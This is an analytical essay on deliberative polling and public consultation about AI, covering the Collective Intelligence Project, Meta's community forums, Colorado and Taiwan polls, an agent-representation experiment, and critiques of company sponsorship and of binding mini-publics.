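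The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes with participants from Prolific, an online research panel. The project's *Democracy and AI* maintains that the dialogues, unlike ordinary polls, bring out "considered judgments" after exposure to trade-offs and disagreement. An hour of reading and writing might do that for some people, but 15 minutes is hardly enough. *Democracy and AI* counts more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025, whereas the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts more than 6,000 in seven rounds. The samples cover about 70 countries but can include only people who do online research tasks, which is a serious limit for a programme that aims to represent the globe.

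The index also reports that 17% of participants in the dialogues find AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would consider having one, while 54% accept AI companions for lonely people. The 17% is compatible with the 37% in Meta's forum because the countries differ and many people would allow things they don't find acceptable.

In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project joined the industry-wide forum on AI agents that Stanford ran with Meta and five other companies. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the project worked closely with the forum to develop a round of Global Dialogues, in which more than a thousand people took part. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants wanted agents to ask permission in high-stakes settings even if that made the agents slower, and that 94% of those who used AI daily at work wanted a human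 to step in after an error. The project passed these findings to the forum, whose participants also favoured approval before risky actions. This comes close to using the two methods in sequence, although the project describes its influence on the forum only in general terms.

### AI agents that stand in for people

A more recent paper, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing people in the discussion with AI agents. An agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents, while a further agent drafts the policy.

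The researchers tested this by asking 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each participant tried three processes in random order. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The paper's headline result is that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the most favourable of the paper's three satisfaction measures, and the effect sizes for the other two imply about 58% and 40%.

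Even in the direct discussion, each participant talked to four AI agents and no other people, so it was not much like a deliberative poll. The researchers also asked participants to compare being represented by an agent with having a discussion among humans. Opinion split evenly, but the participants had not tried the human discussion.

Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Without a comparison group that only answered twice, it is hard to know how much of this change came from persuasion and how much came from people dividing a budget slightly differently the second time.

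The agents also have weaknesses. In 1,000 trial discussions with simulated people, they agreed so readily on written policies that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to budgets. In nearly 6,000 further simulations, agents gained influence when they were told to write at length or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Stanford's platform limits everyone to 45 seconds at a time, and Anthis and colleagues suggest similar speaking budgets for agents but have not tested them.

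They recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. Agents might be most useful where a deliberative poll is impossible, for example on a decision that depends on confidential information a company can't show to hundreds of strangers. The experiment did not include such a case.

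## Legitimacy, company sponsorship and what happens to the results

Critics worry about companies polling the public on their own products, because the company can choose the subject, decide how to announce the findings and then do nothing about them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, which would apply even if the company did everything right.

### Who chose the questions

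Meta sponsored the 2023 forum, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that designed and ran it with Stanford's lab. Meta also picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Chang and colleagues write that Stanford directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the consultancy, which leaves it unclear who drafted which of the 38 proposals. Their account of the design calls the advisory committee "distinguished" but does not name its members, so readers cannot judge from it how independent they were.

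The proposals covered twelve topics, all concerning how a chatbot should treat its user, such as which sources it should draw on, how predictable it should be and whether it should use emotional cues. Participants did not consider whether Meta should release chatbots at all, who should be liable when one causes harm, or how the company should earn money from them. The last omission became more important in December 2025, when Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which advertisements to show them. The forum's participants had accepted the use of past conversations to improve the service, with notice and a delete button, but that should not be read as consent to advertising.

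In Meta's defence, any agenda has to leave some questions out, and a company can act only on questions within its power. Meta says it looks for topics that are important, involve hard trade-offs and affect more than one product. Sponsorship also doesn't always keep regulation off the agenda. At Meta's 2025 forum on wearables, participants considered who should decide how people use smart glasses. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Americans wanted workplaces and schools to have the main say on their own premises, while Indians also saw a significant role for government there.

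This is a good defence of the 2023 forum as product research. Chang and colleagues go further and call the forum's questions "the beginnings of a social contract" between people and chatbots. But a social contract would surely cover who pays for damage, and here one party chose the topics. Outside vetting helps only a little, because a committee that checks the arguments for and against each proposal can correct a slanted argument but has nothing to check when a proposal is left out.

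### Polls on public policy in Colorado and Taiwan

Two other polls that Stanford's lab helped to run took their questions from public policy. The first, in October 2025, was about a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about people. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the law required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact, notify consumers before using one for a "consequential decision", and explain the decision-making afterwards. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the poll's topics as workplaces, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use such systems. Meta's 2023 agenda left out the legal responsibilities of developers.

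The lab polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is too small to show much about opinion in the state. Its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so 60% support in the poll could be minority support among Coloradans. In its summary, the lab leaves the results to a separate report and does not say who paid for the poll.

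Colorado's legislators then replaced the law. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, the new law, SB-189, is a significant rewrite that weakens the original. A month before the original rules were due to take effect, legislators dropped the requirement for companies to assess the risk of discrimination in advance. There is no sign that the poll influenced them in either direction.

Taiwan's poll had a closer connection to government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned it with two other public bodies, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, also lists the funder as a non-governmental organisation, which is hard to reconcile with a government commission. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event with Stanford's lab on 23 March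 2024. The organisers texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, a rate of under 1%. They selected from these by age, gender and region, and 436 people attended the whole afternoon and completed both surveys. About 88% of them had a college degree, so they were not a cross-section of Taiwan despite the random invitations.

Participants considered how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information such as deepfakes, and whether platforms or the government should take the lead. The table gives the percentage who agreed with some of the proposals, taken from *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

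| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| Fine platforms heavily if their misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4 | 83.5 |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1 | 55.6 |

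At least 71.5% of participants gave "primary responsibility" to both the platforms and the government, so the poll did not settle its first question. The 27.5-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms is more informative. The ministry reports no control group, but opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in an afternoon without the event. The fall is also evidence against the idea that deliberation about companies simply makes people want more regulation.

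A government sponsor also has interests. In December 2023 the ministry had set up a centre to evaluate AI products, with help from one of the bodies that co-commissioned the poll. In the poll, 87.9% agreed with a proposal that this centre should add information integrity to its tests. Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points, to 68.2%.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs followed up on 17 April by discussing the participants' concerns with AI companies. In *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, the ministry names Meta, Google and Microsoft among those it invited. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to the new centre, but this did not oblige them to do so. The ministry also links the poll to a draft anti-fraud law, which required online advertisements to disclose deepfaked images of people. The legislature passed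 the law that July. But the ministry says only that the draft matched public expectations, and the government might well have proposed the same rule without the poll.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta gives one example of a product change, the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection that creators can use in public spaces on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Meta says its 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, which involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, played "a direct role" in that change. In an overview of its forums updated in March 2026, Meta promises periodic reports on the impact of each one, but it names no change that followed from the 2022 pilot on climate misinformation or from the AI forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

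Meta's other statements are vague. In April 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings on chatbots because the results could help plan future work. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment to using this kind of input was "very real."

The results on companionship can be roughly compared with Meta's own rules. More than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could do. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, reports that the rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist,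 had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies. He said the company should never have allowed such conversations and acknowledged that its enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the updated rules.

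The forum's participants were adults, and the companionship proposal was not specific to children. The Reuters findings are about minors, so they don't establish what Meta decided about romance between chatbots and adults. Still, a chatbot limited to friendly companionship would not flirt with anybody, and Meta had evidently not made that limit a general rule. Its later changes suggest the same. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that Meta restricted minors' access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", which implies that adults could still use them. A spokesperson called these changes "interim" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta added another protection limited to children, which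 lets parents see the topics their children raise with its AI but not the conversations.

Meta could reply that it never promised to obey the forum and that the results were mixed, since a sizeable minority would have allowed romance if the user was informed. That is a fair reason for not following the majority, but Meta doesn't give it or any other reason in its account of how it uses the forums. Questions from reporters led Meta to change the rules within a month, nearly two years after the forum.

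Governments are often no better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI and concludes that policymakers are not really listening. Public consultations are rarely binding, for good reasons, but Meta has accepted stronger obligations elsewhere. Its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and the company has to respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations. Meta could commit to answering a forum's main findings in the same way. Anthropic went further in one respect in 2023, when it trained an experimental model on principles the public had helped to write.

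*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats both Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as initial steps towards democratic governance of AI. That seems a fair description of Meta's forum in 2023, but it is harder to apply to a series of forums on AI after which the company has still not named a decision that changed.

### Regulation and reputation

Some critics suspect that companies hold these events to keep regulators away or to look good. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, deliberative process and outcome of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It makes sense to assess purpose and outcome separately, because a company with bad motives can still commission a good poll.

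In May 2023, OpenAI launched a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. The company said the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI describing such efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, and notes that Meta takes a similar view of its forums. The article also finds the industry's messages on regulation mixed. In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation.

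None of this shows that a forum has ever delayed a law. If forums do replace legislation, it probably happens quietly, when a company tells legislators that it already consults the public and is working on voluntary standards. Companies could use the industry-wide forum of 2025 in this way. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's "key focus areas". She also said she looked forward to strengthening industry standards. Shared standards for AI agents would be useful, but a company can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive.

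There is better evidence that Meta used the 2023 forum for publicity. The first finding in Broxmeyer's announcement is that most participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact, and that deliberation had strengthened this view. Social Media Today repeated Meta's findings in the same order. An NBC News story, *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, also led with participants' improved opinion of AI. After deliberation, 54.4% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact. The margin of error is about five points, so it isn't certain that a majority of comparable Americans would have agreed.

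Broxmeyer also lists the finding that most participants accepted humanlike chatbots if the user is informed (51.7% of the Americans did), but omits the companionship limit, which 72.8% of the Americans supported. According to the announcement, participants' "perspectives" changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That number matches the rise in the share of Germans who could define a chatbot's "hallucination". If that is its source, Meta presented a gain in knowledge as a change of opinion.

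A company is entitled to choose which results to highlight, but reporters can ignore its choices if the full results are public. They did so with the 2024 forum. The press coverage listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* includes one headline about chatbots as romantic partners and another about growing concern that chatbots will replace human relationships. A publicity department would not have chosen either. Publishing the full results is therefore a fairly good remedy for selective publicity, as long as someone reads more than the press release.

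### The people who did not deliberate

Lafont would object to treating the results as the public's decision even if Meta had asked all the right questions and followed every answer. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she starts from the premise that people in a democracy should be able to endorse, on reflection, the rules they have to live under. She then argues that deliberation changes minds, so the members of a mini-public, who may resemble the population at first, become less like it the better the deliberation works. Everyone else has missed the arguments and can't know whether they would have found them convincing. Because participants usually still disagree at the end, outsiders also can't tell which side they would have joined.

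Lafont concludes that if such a group had the power to decide, everyone else would have to defer to it blindly, without having chosen its members or being able to vote them out. For example, a Brazilian who doesn't mind a chatbot secretly using past conversations might learn that support for the idea fell among the Brazilian participants. The drop is a sign that some like-minded people changed their minds, but it isn't a reason for this person to do the same.

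Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll only makes recommendations, and that its results are evidence of what others would think in the participants' place. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* adds that news coverage and advocates can pass on the participants' reasons to people who weren't there. Lafont does not object to this advisory use of mini-publics. She supports mini-publics that start a public debate or challenge a decision, but objects to proposals to let them decide.

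Fishkin's reply holds only if the sample is representative, which is doubtful for the 2023 forum, and if participants' reasons reach the public. Broxmeyer's announcement reported what participants concluded but hardly anything about why, and Chang and colleagues left a deeper analysis of participants' reasons to later reports. Larger events would help somewhat. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools for summarising discussion could let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping the small groups, but nearly all of the billions of people who use Meta's apps would still not take part.

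Lafont's argument applies less strongly to a company than to a parliament. Meta's users are already subject to rules written by employees they did not choose, and an advisory forum doesn't make that worse. Making the results binding could solve the problem of uptake, but it would create the kind of forum Lafont objects to. Requiring the company to publish a reasoned response would avoid this objection, since users could then judge the reasons for themselves.

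The weight a recommendation deserves also depends on the poll's safeguards. Outside vetting has become easier to assess since 2023. For the industry-wide forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab named the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights group) and academics from two Indian institutions as vetters of the briefing. Some of them also answered participants' questions, so the same people helped shape both main sources of information.

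University analysis makes it much harder for a company to hide an unfavorable result, but the analysts aren't necessarily neutral about their own method, as the lab's overstatement about its 2023 samples shows. Fishkin said of the industry-wide forum that "we're building trust", which a sponsor wants even if it hasn't earned that trust.

Publishing the results does the most good, because readers don't have to trust either the company or the university. Anyone can compare Stanford's tables for 2023 with Meta's announcement and see that the announcement leaves out the companionship limit. The lab's public summary of the industry-wide forum lacks such figures, so readers can't use it to check the six companies' statements in the same way.
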